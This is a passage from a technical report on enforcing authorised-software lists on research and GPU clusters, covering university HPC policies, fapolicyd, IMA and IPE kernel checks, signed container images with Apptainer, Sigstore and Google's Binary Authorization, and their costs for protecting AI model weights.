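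Administrators produce these versions with build systems, mainly Spack and EasyBuild. A Spack recipe describes how to obtain and compile a program and lists its versions, dependencies and optional features. The instructions for administrators at UC Davis HPC use GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules, as an example. The administrator first checks the options, because the defaults may not suit the request. Support for Nvidia GPUs, for instance, is off by default. Spack then works out a complete set of compatible choices for the program and all its dependencies, a step called concretisation. If that succeeds, the administrator starts the installation; otherwise, the instructions suggest passing the problem to a more experienced colleague.

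Each build option multiplies the number of possible installations. Three versions of GROMACS, each built with two compilers and with GPU support on or off, make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 variants. A choice between two libraries for passing messages between nodes doubles that to 24, before counting different versions of the dependencies. Spack installs each variant in its own folder and gives it a hash computed from the recipe and build settings. Unlike the file hashes on an authorised list, this hash would not change if someone later altered the program.

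EasyBuild reduces the number of combinations by grouping a compiler, a message-passing library and mathematical libraries into a fixed set called a toolchain. Administrators build many programs with the same toolchain, so users can load them together with less risk of conflict. Even so, NC State HPC's *Install FAQ* cites the "huge number of permutations" of versions, dependencies and options as the reason staff must keep the set of supported programs small.

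An authorised list does not necessarily need 24 entries to cover 24 variants. If only administrators can write to the central software folder, one path entry can cover everything in it, and the build system's records show what the folder contains. However, this also keeps old versions authorised. Python 2.7 has had no official security fixes since 2020, yet Virginia uses it to show users of its restricted machines how to install a particular version. Keeping such versions for reproducibility may be justified on an isolated machine, but each one should count as an exception with an owner and an end date.

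A module catalogue makes approved software easy to find but does not block other software. A user who knows where another program is stored can run it without loading a module. Users also have access to the build tools. At the University of Wisconsin, CHTC's *Install Software Using Spack* explains how researchers can connect their own copy of Spack to the central one, so that their private installations reuse the approved libraries. This saves time and disk space, but no administrator has reviewed the resulting programs.

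### Python packages and users' own code

On Virginia's restricted machines, the researcher could not install the simulation program herself, but she could install her data-loading library in a minute. The centre lets users install any Python package from PyPI, the main public registry, or from the conda-forge and Bioconda collections, and any package for the statistical language R from CRAN, using the normal commands. These packages do not need the security review required for even a well-known commercial program, so users can install a package that a stranger uploaded to PyPI the same morning.

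In effect, Virginia lists the sources of these packages instead of the packages. That keeps the list short and spares staff thousands of reviews, though a curated package mirror would make the rule stronger. Virginia relies more on network restrictions. Its virtual machines cannot reach the internet by default, and a principal investigator who needs a site must request access and pass a security review. According to UVA Research Computing's *Miniforge and UVA HPC*, package installations on Rio go through a proxy server. If the proxy permits only downloads from the approved sources, it also limits where a malicious package could send the project's data.

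Florida is stricter on HiPerGator-RV, where virtual machines generally have no internet access. A command that fetches a package from PyPI would fail there, so packages must be preinstalled or brought in by an approved file transfer. On the main HiPerGator cluster, the centre recommends that users install packages themselves with Conda, which keeps each project's packages in a separate environment. UFIT Research Computing still consider the main cluster compliant with Revision 3, based on a certificate from HITRUST, a private certification body. They have mapped HITRUST's controls to NIST's, and they warn that users are responsible for meeting some of them. Such a mapping can show that a policy exists for each requirement, but it is weak evidence that the cluster would refuse to run an unlisted program.

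These sites do little individual review of the code in users' own folders. Jobs on Rio cannot access home folders, so users have to keep scripts and Conda environments in project storage. This restriction comes from how the cluster connects to its storage, and it involves no check of what the code does.

### Complaints and replies

Researchers complain most about software that is missing or conflicts with other software. AI Biology's *How to make conda/mamba environment and custom Jupyter kernels on HiPerGator*, written for a course, reports that none of the ready-made Python setups contained the combination of packages the class needed. Users can install missing packages with pip, the standard Python installer, but these can conflict with versions that the centre maintains. Florida's administrators give the same warning and recommend Conda, which in practice means that users maintain their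 own software.

Administrators mostly cite their workload when users ask for more help. University at Buffalo CCR's *Software Installation Policy* tells users that staffing levels do not allow individual installations, though they can propose software for the shared catalogue through a public request page. The University of Georgia's centre gives priority to packages that many users need, according to GACRC's *Software Installation/Update*. These ordinary clusters have no duty to block software, yet they already cannot keep up with individual requests. A centre that had to approve every package would need more staff, fewer users or an allowlist with much broader entries.

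Purdue tried the strict version in its first environment for CUI, built in Amazon's government cloud in 2015 and 2016, where staff had to vet, document and install every package individually. Users complained mainly about the cost, and staff concluded that the system was also too different from the university's ordinary clusters, where researchers had a large software collection ready to load. In 2019 Purdue replaced it with Weber, an on-campus cluster for export-controlled research and work under SP 800-171. Weber uses the same design as the ordinary clusters, with tighter network controls and its own copies of the software repositories. The change halved the price to faculty, although most of that saving probably came from leaving the cloud rather than from easier software approval.

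### Signatures in place of technical blocks

Users of these environments lack administrator rights, so they cannot replace system software. Florida and Virginia also restrict internet access, and Purdue gives Weber users temporary Windows machines that it deletes when they log off. None of these measures checks a program against a list of approved software when the program starts, so a researcher who can write a script in her project folder and run Python can usually run that script.

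Universities rely on user agreements to cover the gap. Every member of a Virginia project signs an agreement on how to use the environment, and signs again for each new project. Participants in an export-controlled project at Florida sign the project's technology control plan, and the centre tells them that it logs all activity and that violations can have severe consequences. Florida's 2018 security plan had separate rules of behaviour for ordinary and privileged users. Purdue RCAC's *Weber User Guide* displays a notice that users consent to monitoring and to inspection of their data, and that unauthorised use can bring criminal and civil penalties. Even on an ordinary cluster, Texas Tech University's *Request Software* requires users to click "Agree" to the centre's policies before they can request a program.

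Agreements suit universities in some respects because they cost little, do not slow down jobs, and give the university grounds to discipline someone who deliberately installs forbidden software. Under Revision 3's non-binding discussion, they may also count as a procedural way to enforce the policy. An assessor testing the policy could reasonably ask for more, such as logs of which programs ran and evidence that somebody reads them.

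An agreement does not, however, prevent an honest researcher from installing a tampered package by mistake, and it is unlikely to deter a spy who has already decided to break the law. Monitoring may reveal either afterwards. Relying on agreements and monitoring may be acceptable for a small project with participants screened by the university and data that cannot easily leave. It is much less acceptable for a laboratory whose model weights would remain valuable to a thief long after he was identified from the logs.

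## Blocking unlisted programs on a Linux GPU node

Agreements and logs help a university deal with someone who has already run the wrong program. A server can instead check each program as it starts and refuse any that is not on a list. In Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a commercial version of Linux widely used on servers, a background service called fapolicyd (file access policy daemon) does this. Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples wants to train a model on a compute node with eight GPUs that runs RHEL 10 with fapolicyd switched on.

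### From a command to a decision

When a user types "python3", the shell asks the kernel to execute the Python interpreter. The kernel pauses the request and sends fapolicyd a permission event through fanotify, an interface that lets one program approve or refuse other programs' access to files. fapolicyd needs Linux 4.20 or later, because older kernels have no separate permission event for executing a file rather than just opening it.

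fapolicyd then collects information about the process making the request, such as its user and the program it is running, and about the file, such as its path and type. It looks the file up in its trust database, which is its authorised software list. If the administrator has turned on integrity checking, it also compares the file's size or hash with the recorded value. It then works through its rules from top to bottom, applies the first one that matches, and sends the decision to the kernel. If the decision is to deny, the researcher sees "Operation not permitted", and most of the standard rules also write the refusal to the audit log.

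According to *File Access Policy Daemon*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the developers' notes, the thread that made the request has to wait until fapolicyd decides. This happens each time the program opens a file, including every library and Python module it loads. A training script can easily cause thousands of decisions before its first calculation, although fapolicyd caches its lookups to speed up repeated requests.

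Slightly simplified, and in order, the default rules are:

1. Refuse programs that someone starts through the system's program loader instead of directly.
2. Let any program open a shared library that is in the trust database, and refuse all other shared libraries.
3. Let trusted programs execute.
4. Let any program open a script or module that is in the trust database, and refuse all others.
5. Refuse every other execution.
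6. Let any program open any other file.

In fapolicyd's notation, the first half of rule 2 is `allow perm=open all : ftype=application/x-sharedlib trust=1`. Rule 6 matters for model weights, which are neither libraries nor scripts. Any program allowed to run can open them, unless ordinary file permissions prevent it.

### How files get into the trust database

Administrators of a RHEL node do not have to write most of the list themselves. Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*, the current guide for RHEL 10, explains that the service trusts whatever the system's package manager, RPM, has installed and recorded. An RPM plugin notifies fapolicyd of each update, so an administrator who installs a new compiler does not also have to approve it. The list is therefore only as selective as the administrators are about what they install. They sometimes still have to update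 it manually. Oracle's *About the File Access Policy Daemon*, which covers the same service in Oracle Linux, tells administrators to reload the database if they use the rpm command directly.

For software from elsewhere, an administrator can add a file or folder with one command and then update the database. Each local entry contains a path, a size and a SHA-256 hash, according to Debian's *fapolicyd.trust*. The administrator can also write a custom rule, for example to let one group of users run one program, but Red Hat recommends trust entries because each extra rule can slow down decisions.

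By default, fapolicyd does not check a file's recorded size or hash, so it trusts whatever file is at the listed path. If the researcher owns an approved folder, malware running under her account could overwrite a file there and keep its approval. Checking file sizes reliably catches only accidental damage. Checking SHA-256 hashes prevents this attack but is slower. Red Hat's guide demonstrates integrity checking by overwriting one text viewer with another and showing that fapolicyd blocks the altered file.

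The size of the database could also become a problem. The sample report in the developers' notes on Ecosyste.ms shows 10,792 pages in use. Each page has room for eight 512-byte entries, which gives a total of about 86,000 files. A Python environment for deep learning can contain tens of thousands of files, so approving environments for a few researchers could double the list. An administrator can enlarge the database, but nobody is likely to read a list that long.

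### The US defence configuration guide

The US Defense Information Systems Agency publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), which tell administrators how to configure particular products. The March 2026 guide for RHEL 10 requires administrators to install fapolicyd (STIG Viewer, *RHEL 10 must have the "fapolicy" module installed*, 2026) and set an allow-by-exception policy. *RHEL 10 must be configured to employ a deny-all, permit-by-exception policy* (STIG Viewer, 2026) requires the service to be in enforcement mode, so a site that stays in permissive mode, fapolicyd's name for audit mode, fails the check. The guide recommends permissive mode only while administrators build the list of allowed programs, and warns that a wrong configuration may leave the system unusable.

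To pass the STIG scan, the rules also have to end with a line that denies everything. The rules that Red Hat ships may not. In Red Hat's *STIG scan fails on xccdf_org.ssgproject.content_rule_fapolicy_default_deny*, an engineer reported that a RHEL 8 system failed the scan because this line was missing, even though he had chosen the STIG profile at installation. Adding the line after the shipped rules would satisfy the scan but probably change little, since those rules already block unlisted programs and then allow all remaining files to be opened.

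The guide's sample of acceptable rules includes one that lets Python 3.7 open any Python source file, trusted or not. A node with that rule could pass the check and still let Python run unapproved scripts. The rule also appears in the RHEL 9 guide, in Stigaview's *The RHEL 9 fapolicy module must be configured to employ a deny-all*, so it may be an old example that nobody has revised.

The STIG requirement's wording closely follows CM-7(5), NIST's allow-by-exception control, but STIG Viewer maps it to CM-7(2), which does not require an authorised list. It also maps it to requirement 3.4.7 of SP 800-171 instead of 3.4.8, so a university that passes the scan may still have to show an assessor how it meets 3.4.8.

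### A Python environment and a training job

The researcher first creates a separate Python environment for her project. Conda, which several university centres recommend, would install its own copy of Python in her user folder, and fapolicyd would refuse to run it. The standard tool usually links to the system's interpreter, which fapolicyd trusts, but it also adds its own copy of the installer, pip, which fapolicyd doesn't trust. She could use the system's pip instead.

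She installs her data-loading library, which contains Python modules and an extension compiled to machine code. Downloading and unpacking it mostly works, because the rules do not stop her from saving files. But fapolicyd blocks her own script, since it is a Python file in her home directory that no package manager put there. If the script could run, fapolicyd would still refuse the library when the script tried to import it.

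After an administrator approves the environment and the script and the job starts, the training framework's just-in-time compilation may produce three kinds of code, which fapolicyd treats differently. Triton, a compiler that PyTorch uses, saves small helper libraries to disk and loads them into Python. fapolicyd blocks these because they are new, unlisted shared libraries. If a framework writes machine code for the processor directly into memory, fapolicyd has no file to check. GPU code goes to the device through the driver. fapolicyd may detect a program opening a saved copy of that code, but it cannot monitor what the GPU executes.

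All of this assumes that fapolicyd monitors the file system holding the researcher's files. It monitors only the file system types listed in its settings, and administrators can run a check for missing types. If the type of the cluster's shared file system is not listed, the outcome is very different, as the last column of the table shows.

| Step | Default rules, file system watched | Default rules, researcher's file system not watched |
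|---|---|---|
| Start the system's Python | Permitted | Permitted |
| Create the environment and download the package | Mostly permitted | Permitted; files there not seen |
| Run the researcher's script | Blocked until approved | Not seen |
| Import the package's Python modules | Blocked until approved | Not seen |
| Load the compiled extension | Blocked until approved | Not seen |
| Load a helper library compiled during the run | Blocked | Not seen |
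| Run machine code generated in memory | Not seen | Not seen |
| Run generated code on the GPU | Not seen | Not seen |

So one setting determines whether fapolicyd blocks nearly everything the researcher does or detects almost none of it. In either case, the administrator could truthfully report that the service is in enforcement mode.

There are several ways to make the watched node usable. The administrator can approve her environment file by file, but each new package and each edit to her script needs another approval if hash checking is on. The developers describe a rule that lets members of a trusted group run scripts from their home directories. That would spare her the wait, but it would allow any script that malware saved there under her account. For a long production run, the operators could package the finished environment, including the scripts and helper libraries, with RPM and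 install it on every node.

Containers are harder to support. The RHEL 10 guide warns that fapolicyd does not account for namespaces, the kernel feature that gives each container its own view of the system, and can therefore interfere with starting containers. Red Hat's *fapolicyd default rule file 30-patterns.rules prevents starting containers* describes a case on RHEL 9 in which the rule against starting programs through the loader treated a legitimate container start as an attempt to evade the policy, so the container failed every time. Red Hat's *IoP services fail when fapolicyd is enabled* reports that the same conflict stopped services in Satellite, Red Hat's tool for managing groups of servers. On clusters where most jobs run in containers, operators would need to solve this first, perhaps by approving whole images instead of the files inside them.

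### Checks inside the kernel

fapolicyd is an ordinary service that advises the kernel. Linux also has two mechanisms that make the decision inside the kernel and rely on cryptographic proof instead of a package manager's records.

One way to block unlisted programs is appraisal under the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Someone signs a hash of each approved file and stores it in an extended attribute, a label kept with the file. Before executing the file, the kernel computes its hash again and compares it with the signed one. IMA needs a kernel that includes it, the right keys in the kernel's keyring and a policy that says which files to check. Every file system that holds programs must also support extended attributes, so operators of a parallel file system would have to confirm that theirs does. fapolicyd can use the hashes IMA has stored instead of computing its own, but administrators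 have to set up IMA separately.

The other is Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, it checks where a file came from and whether that source could have been changed. For example, a policy can allow everything on a volume protected by dm-verity, which checks the whole volume against a single hash, or individual files protected by fs-verity, which checks each file against its own hash. To enforce a policy from boot, the operator builds a small one into the kernel. Later policies must be signed with a key the kernel trusts, and an older version cannot replace a newer one.

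IPE works best on machines with a fixed purpose, such as network firewalls, and its developers consider it a long way from suiting general-purpose computers. One reason is that most Linux distributions sign their packages but not the individual files inside. On a GPU node, IPE suits the operating system image, which administrators can make read-only, but not the folder where researchers install new libraries.

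| | fapolicyd | IMA appraisal | IPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | Installed packages and local entries | A signed hash for each file | A verified volume, file or boot image |
| Needs from the boot process | The service starts before users log in | IMA in the kernel, with keys and a policy | IPE in the kernel, with a built-in first policy |
| Needs from the file system | A type that the service watches | Extended attributes | dm-verity or fs-verity for files outside the boot image |
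| Script passed to Python | Refused if untrusted and on a watched file system | Not covered unless Python asks | Not covered unless Python asks |
| Code generated in memory | Not seen | Not covered | Cannot be verified |

IPE can't verify code that a program generates in memory, but it can block that code from running. The kernel documentation includes a log entry in which IPE, under a deny-by-default policy, rejects a program's request for executable memory not backed by a file. Such a policy could stop a framework from compiling any code for the processor. The operator would then have to relax the policy or find a framework that doesn't need such memory.

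An attacker who gains administrator rights can defeat fapolicyd by changing its rules or turning it off. Its developers accept this and argue that administrators can disable the kernel's mechanisms too. Signed policies make IPE somewhat harder to subvert because an attacker with those rights cannot load a policy that allows everything, but the attacker can still switch IPE to permissive mode. These tools are most useful before an attacker has taken over the machine, when they can block the programs that someone with a stolen user account would need to extend the attack.

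### Approving Python without approving its scripts

When a researcher runs a script with Python, the kernel executes only the Python interpreter, so a check on execution covers the interpreter but not the script. This interpreter gap affects most of the code that researchers write on a training cluster.

According to *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a proposal on Python's discussion forum, IMA can check the interpreter and a script that a user executes directly. It does not check a script passed to the interpreter, a module that a script imports, or code typed at the prompt. IPE has the same limit for scripts passed to an interpreter.

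The gap is narrower for fapolicyd because it also checks files when they are opened. Under its default rules, Python cannot open an untrusted module on a watched file system. But fapolicyd cannot check commands that a person types. Its developers see little difference between a shell script and the same commands typed by hand, and they aim to check the programs those commands start. They also warn that some interpreters read a script gradually, so someone with permission to change the file could add to it after fapolicyd has checked it. A site that adds a rule to let researchers run their own scripts restores much of the gap.

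Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, added a way for an interpreter to ask the kernel whether a script may run. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, the interpreter passes the open file to the kernel with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag, and the kernel applies its usual checks without executing anything. The cover letter for these changes, archived by Openwall (2024), says that controlling scripts is necessary to close a major gap in IMA. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference list four proposals that preceded this design, and the version they recommend was at least the nineteenth.

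Two settings control what the interpreter may run. One restricts it to script files that the kernel would allow to execute, and the other forbids typed commands. Both are off by default, but the interpreter can still request the kernel's check so that administrators can see in their logs what enforcement would block. Restricting script files alone suits trustworthy users who might run a malicious script by mistake, such as most researchers. Forbidding typed commands alone suits services whose scripts another mechanism already verifies, and using both settings suits services that should run only trusted scripts. Forbidding typed commands would probably be too strict for research, because people who work in notebooks send code to Python a few lines at a time.

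The kernel cannot force an interpreter to make this check, so Python's developers or whoever builds the cluster's copy of Python must add it. In the forum discussion, a developer replied that adding such checks to standard Python was not "on the table currently", partly because it would imply a promise of security that the project lacked the staff to keep. He suggested that sites build their own interpreter and use audit hooks, which let Python call a checking function before it does something sensitive. The proposer had found an open request for Perl but no sign of progress in other interpreters. The example node may also lack the kernel feature, because RHEL 10 uses a kernel based on Linux 6.12 and has the feature only if Red Hat has added it separately.

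Even with full support, a script could change after the check but before Python reads it. Patchew's *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* proposes letting interpreters block changes to a script while they are using it. Someone other than the researcher would still have to approve each version of her script, because malware in her account might be able to use any signing key she had.

### Delays, hangs and failed updates

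fapolicyd's developers expect no noticeable delay on a typical desktop, but a larger delay on systems that briefly open many different files. Starting a Python training job does this. In the sample report on Ecosyste.ms, fapolicyd allowed 70,397 requests and denied four, with at most seven requests waiting at once. About 78 per cent of its file lookups came from the cache. The remaining 17,964 were slower, and with SHA-256 checking, each would also have required hashing the file.

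Published figures for start-up delay on GPU nodes are hard to find, so this estimate is rough. If each decision took 0.1 milliseconds and each process opened 10,000 files, fapolicyd would add one second to a process's start-up. A training job usually runs one process, called a rank, for each GPU. The decisions for eight ranks on a node would take eight seconds if fapolicyd handled them one at a time, and less if the cache helped. Each node runs its own copy of fapolicyd, so nodes would make these decisions in parallel, and the job would wait only for the slowest node.

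Hashing puts a heavier load on shared storage because the node has to read each file in full. If 1,000 nodes each hashed five gigabytes of libraries from the same parallel file system, the storage would have to deliver five terabytes before training began. Copying the libraries to each node's own disk in advance would avoid most of that load.

The clearest measured slowdown is in compiling. Red Hat's *High CPU activity on fapolicyd and slowness when building a project* reports that building a large project from source can take four times as long with fapolicyd running, while the service uses up to a full processor core. At that rate, a GPU extension that normally compiles in 15 minutes would take an hour. Operators could move compilation to a dedicated build server, where they could also check the results.

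fapolicyd can also slow down a network file server until clients cannot connect, according to Red Hat's *NFS server is slow on opening files due to fapolicyd*. Red Hat's *fapolicyd makes nfsd unresponsive* describes a customer who needed fapolicyd on such a server to meet the SP 800-171 security profile, and the fault was still listed as unresolved. These faults are a problem for NIST's HPC overlay, which relaxes the authorised list for researchers' own software but applies it unchanged to storage servers.

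Since version 1.3.8, fapolicyd can ignore chosen file systems to reduce the load. The developers intend this for places that hold only data, such as caches and logs, and the service ignores a file system only if Linux already prevents programs there from executing directly. The option would suit a folder of training data but not one of Python packages, since Python could read modules there without any check. The defence guide for RHEL 10 shows version 1.3.3, so some sites may not have the option yet.

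A fault in fapolicyd can also stop a node completely, because other programs have to wait for its decisions. Red Hat's *fapolicyd process blocks, leading to system hang in RHEL 9* describes cases where the service was stuck for more than two minutes. The developers warn that attaching a debugger to fapolicyd can freeze the whole machine.

Updates have caused some of the worst failures. When an update replaced a program that was still running, the kernel marked the old file as deleted, and earlier versions of fapolicyd stopped trusting the program. Red Hat reported that some systems could not start afterwards, and that in one case the kernel crashed during the installation of package 130 of 499. Red Hat fixed this fault, but others followed. Santos reported in *rpm-plugin-fapolicyd breaks system upgrade, leaving yum in hung state* that updates hung on RHEL 8. During upgrades from RHEL 9.0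 to 9.1, fapolicyd sometimes blocked new files because it had not recorded them in time. Red Hat fixed this in November 2022.

Operators can limit this risk by updating a few idle nodes first, with fapolicyd enforcing its rules, and running a short training job on them before updating the rest. Switching the service to permissive mode for the update instead avoids some failed installations, but it leaves the nodes unprotected until someone remembers to turn enforcement back on.

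## Signed container images and OpenAI's research clusters

On clusters where jobs run in containers, operators can allowlist whole container images instead of the files inside them. Each image needs only one entry, its digest, which is a hash of the image's entire contents. This makes the list much shorter, but approving an image also approves every library in it, including any that nobody has examined.

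### One image from build to start

Suppose the researcher wants her data-loading library in the image her team uses for training. She adds one line to the build file, and a build service assembles a new image from Python, the training framework, the library and everything they depend on. A scanner then compares the packages in the image with databases of known flaws.

If the scan finds nothing serious, a person or an automated service signs the image's digest with a private key. The signer can also attach an attestation, a signed statement, for example, that the image came from the approved build service or passed a scan. In Google Cloud's version, an attestation records the image's digest and its location in the registry, the server that stores images.

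People usually request an image by its tag, a label such as "latest" that the image's owner can move to another image. A cluster that checks the signature on "latest" and then starts "latest" could therefore start an image it hasn't checked, if the tag moves between the two steps. SUSE's *Signature verifier policies*, a guide for people who write such checks, makes them responsible for ensuring that the container starts from the verified digest, not the tag.

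When the researcher submits her job, an admission controller accepts or rejects it. The cluster's control software calls this program after confirming who the user is and before starting the job. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes mistakes that a valid login alone would not prevent, such as a developer deploying a test program by accident or someone in a hurry skipping the tests. If the image has the required signatures, a node downloads it by digest and starts it. The admission controller does not check individual files as the job opens them, so it avoids the thousands of decisions that slow down fapolicyd.

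### Apptainer's Execution Control List

Many supercomputing centres use Apptainer, a container system designed for machines with many users. Its images are single files in the Singularity Image Format (SIF). The file also contains the image's signature, according to Apptainer's security guide, so a node can check an image on a shared file system without contacting a registry. One trusted person can sign the image, or several people and services can each sign it to show that it has passed their stage of testing or security review.

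*Security Features of Apptainer vs. Rootless Podman*, a demonstration by the vendor CIQ, uses only a few commands to create a key, sign an image and publish the public key. Whoever creates a key chooses the name attached to it, so an impostor could use an administrator's name. A list of trusted signers therefore has to identify each key by its fingerprint, a value computed from the key.

Administrators keep these fingerprints in a configuration file called the Execution Control List (ECL). Each entry combines a folder, one or more fingerprints and one of three modes, as Apptainer's configuration guide explains:

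- In "whitelist" mode, an image in the folder can run if at least one of the listed keys has signed it.
- In "whitestrict" mode, all the listed keys must have signed it, which suits a site where a build team and a security team both have to approve.
- In "blacklist" mode, an image can run unless its key is on the list. This is deny-by-exception, and an attacker could probably evade it by creating a new key.

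Apptainer checks signatures against a central keyring that every user can read but only an administrator can change, so a researcher cannot approve her own image by importing her own key.

On a default Apptainer installation, any user can bypass these rules, however well they are written. To enforce them, the administrator must run Apptainer in setuid mode, which relies on a helper program that runs with administrator rights regardless of who starts it. A standard installation does not include that helper. The administrator must also turn off unprivileged user namespaces, the kernel feature that lets ordinary users create containers without the helper and so avoid the ECL. Sylabs' *Security in SingularityCE*, the guide to a sister project, gives the same advice. The ECL covers only SIF images, so the administrator has to block other formats, including plain folders, in a separate file.

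Turning off user namespaces also disables most of the features that let users build images without administrator rights, so researchers would have to build them elsewhere. When the ECL is active, Apptainer by default mounts images with the kernel's own file system driver, which it otherwise avoids because a malicious image could use the driver to attack the kernel. The signature check should keep such images out, but if a signer approved one by mistake, the damage could extend beyond a single user's job.

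### Signature checks in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes containers across many servers, leaves signature checks to admission controllers that operators add. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, provides one that converts each image tag to a digest, finds the policies that apply to the image and checks for the signatures or attestations they require. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, an image must satisfy every policy that applies to it, but one accepted signer is enough to satisfy each policy. An operator who wants approval from both the build service and the security team therefore needs a separate policy for each, because listing both signers in one policy would let either approve an image alone.

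A policy can specify a signer by public key or by identity. To sign with an identity, the signer logs in through an ordinary identity provider and receives a certificate, so nobody has to protect a long-lived private key. The policy might accept only certificates issued to one automated build process. By default, the controller relies on Sigstore's public log of signatures, but operators can set up their own. A laboratory probably would, since a public log could reveal who signs its images and when. Policies can also check the content of an attestation, so an operator could reject an image whose vulnerability scan is out of date.

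By default, the controller checks only the namespaces that have opted in. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of the cluster, unrelated to the kernel feature of the same name.) In those namespaces, it rejects any image that no policy covers. Because it doesn't check other namespaces, a researcher who could create one could run unsigned images there. Operators can reverse the default so that the controller checks every namespace except those they exclude. Sigstore's developers warn that this may disrupt the cluster's own system services, and suggest starting with warnings instead of rejections.

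Google sells a similar service, Binary Authorization, for Kubernetes clusters and other container platforms. Each rule can allow all images, block all images or require attestations. The service also has an audit mode, which Google calls dry run. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* distinguishes the signer, who holds the private key and approves an image, from the attestor, a record in the cloud that holds the public key. Security staff often manage attestors while developers or testers sign, so the people who approve images don't have to control the list of accepted approvers.

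Both systems allow exemptions. Sigstore's controller can accept every image from a chosen registry without checking for a signature, and Binary Authorization exempts certain Google registry paths by default because its clusters need those images to start. An operator can add more exemptions by path, tag or digest. Unlike a digest exemption, which permits only one image, a folder exemption also permits any image stored there later, so an auditor should read the exemptions as carefully as the policy.

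### How Google checks its own software

Google had already built such a check, called Binary Authorization for Borg, for Borg, the internal system that runs its services. The company announced a paper about it in December 2019 (Google, 2019). Google now launches more than four billion containers a week on Borg, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

The internal check covers more than the image. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the system as of May 2024, explains that a second engineer normally has to approve each code change. An isolated build service then compiles the code and signs a record of the sources, dependencies and settings it used. By default, a job's starting settings and command-line arguments must also go through review, because changing the arguments can make an approved copy of Python do something quite different.

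Borg also links the check to data access. A job needs cryptographic credentials to identify itself to other services, and Borg issues them only if the job meets the policy for that identity. Google requires the check for identities that can access user data or other sensitive information, and lets development jobs without such access run under looser rules. An AI laboratory could similarly allow only jobs that run approved code to have full access to its most valuable weights.

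In an emergency, a developer can bypass the check by giving a reason. The system keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, it compares running jobs with the current policy. If a job no longer complies, the system alerts its owners but doesn't stop it, which is sensible for a training run that might lose days of work if stopped.

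Google began with audit mode, but Lees and Chuvakin report that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically uses audit mode only briefly to test the rules before enforcing them. Lees and Chuvakin also found it very hard to enforce rules across teams that used different tools, and in many large organisations they favour one central team that controls the route to production. Under that arrangement, a research group that builds images its own way would have to give up some of that freedom.

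Google Cloud acknowledges that the iterative development of machine-learning code is not well suited to human review before deployment. The system makes an exception in those cases, and Google uses alternative controls that the document does not describe. Even with a long-established review process and a single main code repository, Google found that this kind of work needed different treatment.

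### What a signature does not cover

A signature shows who approved an image, not that the image is safe. If an attacker tampered with the data-loading library before the build, the signature would still be valid, and a scanner would probably miss the change because scanners mostly look for previously reported flaws. Google does not have the same review controls for every change outside developers make to the open-source code it imports, and a smaller laboratory is unlikely to do better.

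The signature also doesn't cover code that enters the container after the check. Apptainer can automatically mount the user's home directory and the shared temporary folders inside a container, and by default it lets users mount other folders. For GPU jobs, it also adds driver libraries from the node. A researcher can therefore start a signed image, then run an unsigned script from her home directory or install a package. Because of the interpreter gap, the kernel would not stop Python from reading the script or the package.

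Operators can make the image read-only so a running program cannot replace the approved files. This barely inconveniences a researcher whose scripts are stored elsewhere. But training frameworks save code they compile during a run, so operators have to provide a writable folder. Apptainer can provide temporary space in memory, but the default limit is 64 megabytes, too little for many machine-learning packages. If the folder disappears after each job, the framework has to compile the same code again in the next one.

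Blocking installations during a run is more disruptive. Operators can do this by cutting off the job's access to package registries, which also prevents a malicious script from fetching more tools. If the researcher finds that a package is missing, she has to request a new image instead of typing one command, and an overnight job that expected to download the package will fail. The block doesn't stop her from using packages she has already copied to her home directory.

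Administrators can close that route by restricting mounts, the outside folders that a container can see. In Apptainer, they can switch off the automatic home and temporary folders and forbid users from adding others. But the researcher's script then has to be inside the image, so every edit requires a new build and signature. Operators could leave one folder mounted for data, but it would have to contain only data. Otherwise, researchers would soon put scripts there, and Python would run them.

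### The cost of a one-line change

The total delay from these restrictions depends on how often the team changes its code. In an example with assumed figures, a researcher changes the version number of one library in the build file. The build service takes 20 minutes to rebuild, scan and sign the image and copy it to the nodes, and a reviewer takes another 40 minutes to approve it, so the change takes an hour to reach the cluster.

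Each of the ten people on her team makes two such dependency changes and ten script edits a day, for a total of 20 dependency changes and 100 edits. Files outside the image take one minute to update. In the last design below, a stable, signed base image contains Python, the framework, the GPU libraries and the packages everyone uses. Scripts and additional packages are in a separate, unsigned layer, and only two dependency changes a day require a new base image.

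| Design | Rebuilds per day | Team's waiting time per day | Waiting time per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the image, with a human reviewer | 120 | 120 hours | 12 hours |
| Everything in the image, with automatic approval | 120 | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Packages in the image, scripts outside, with a human reviewer | 20 | About 22 hours | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Signed base image, with scripts and extra packages outside | 2 | About 4 hours | About 24 minutes |

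The strictest design is unworkable because each researcher would wait longer than a working day and the reviewers would be overwhelmed. If each review took ten minutes, 120 requests a day from a team of ten would take 20 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. Automatic approval removes that work, but a service that signs whatever the team submits only records changes and doesn't block any. Researchers would lose less time than the table suggests, because they can do other work while they wait, combine several changes in one request and reuse unchanged parts of an earlier build.

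The base-image design takes the least researcher time of the four, but 118 of the team's 120 daily changes bypass the signature check. It protects the slow-changing software that many jobs share and leaves the fastest-changing code unchecked. That may be a good tradeoff if the unsigned layer cannot reach anything valuable, but it is a poor one if the same job can read the full weights of an unreleased model. The SL5 draft standard focuses largely on such jobs.

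Operators could at least keep a record of the unsigned layer. Google allows some services without access to sensitive data to meet a looser rule, which requires that the company can trace running code to its readable source. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if the author never submitted it for review. A research cluster could similarly save a copy of each job's scripts and packages when the job starts, along with the submitter's name. This would add little delay and help investigators after a theft, but it wouldn't prevent one.

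### What OpenAI has published about its clusters

OpenAI has used Kubernetes for research for years. Its *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes clusters that supported both large models such as GPT-3 and fast, small-scale experiments. OpenAI valued this setup because it let research teams move faster and scale up without changing their code. A policy of checking every container image would have to preserve much of that speed.

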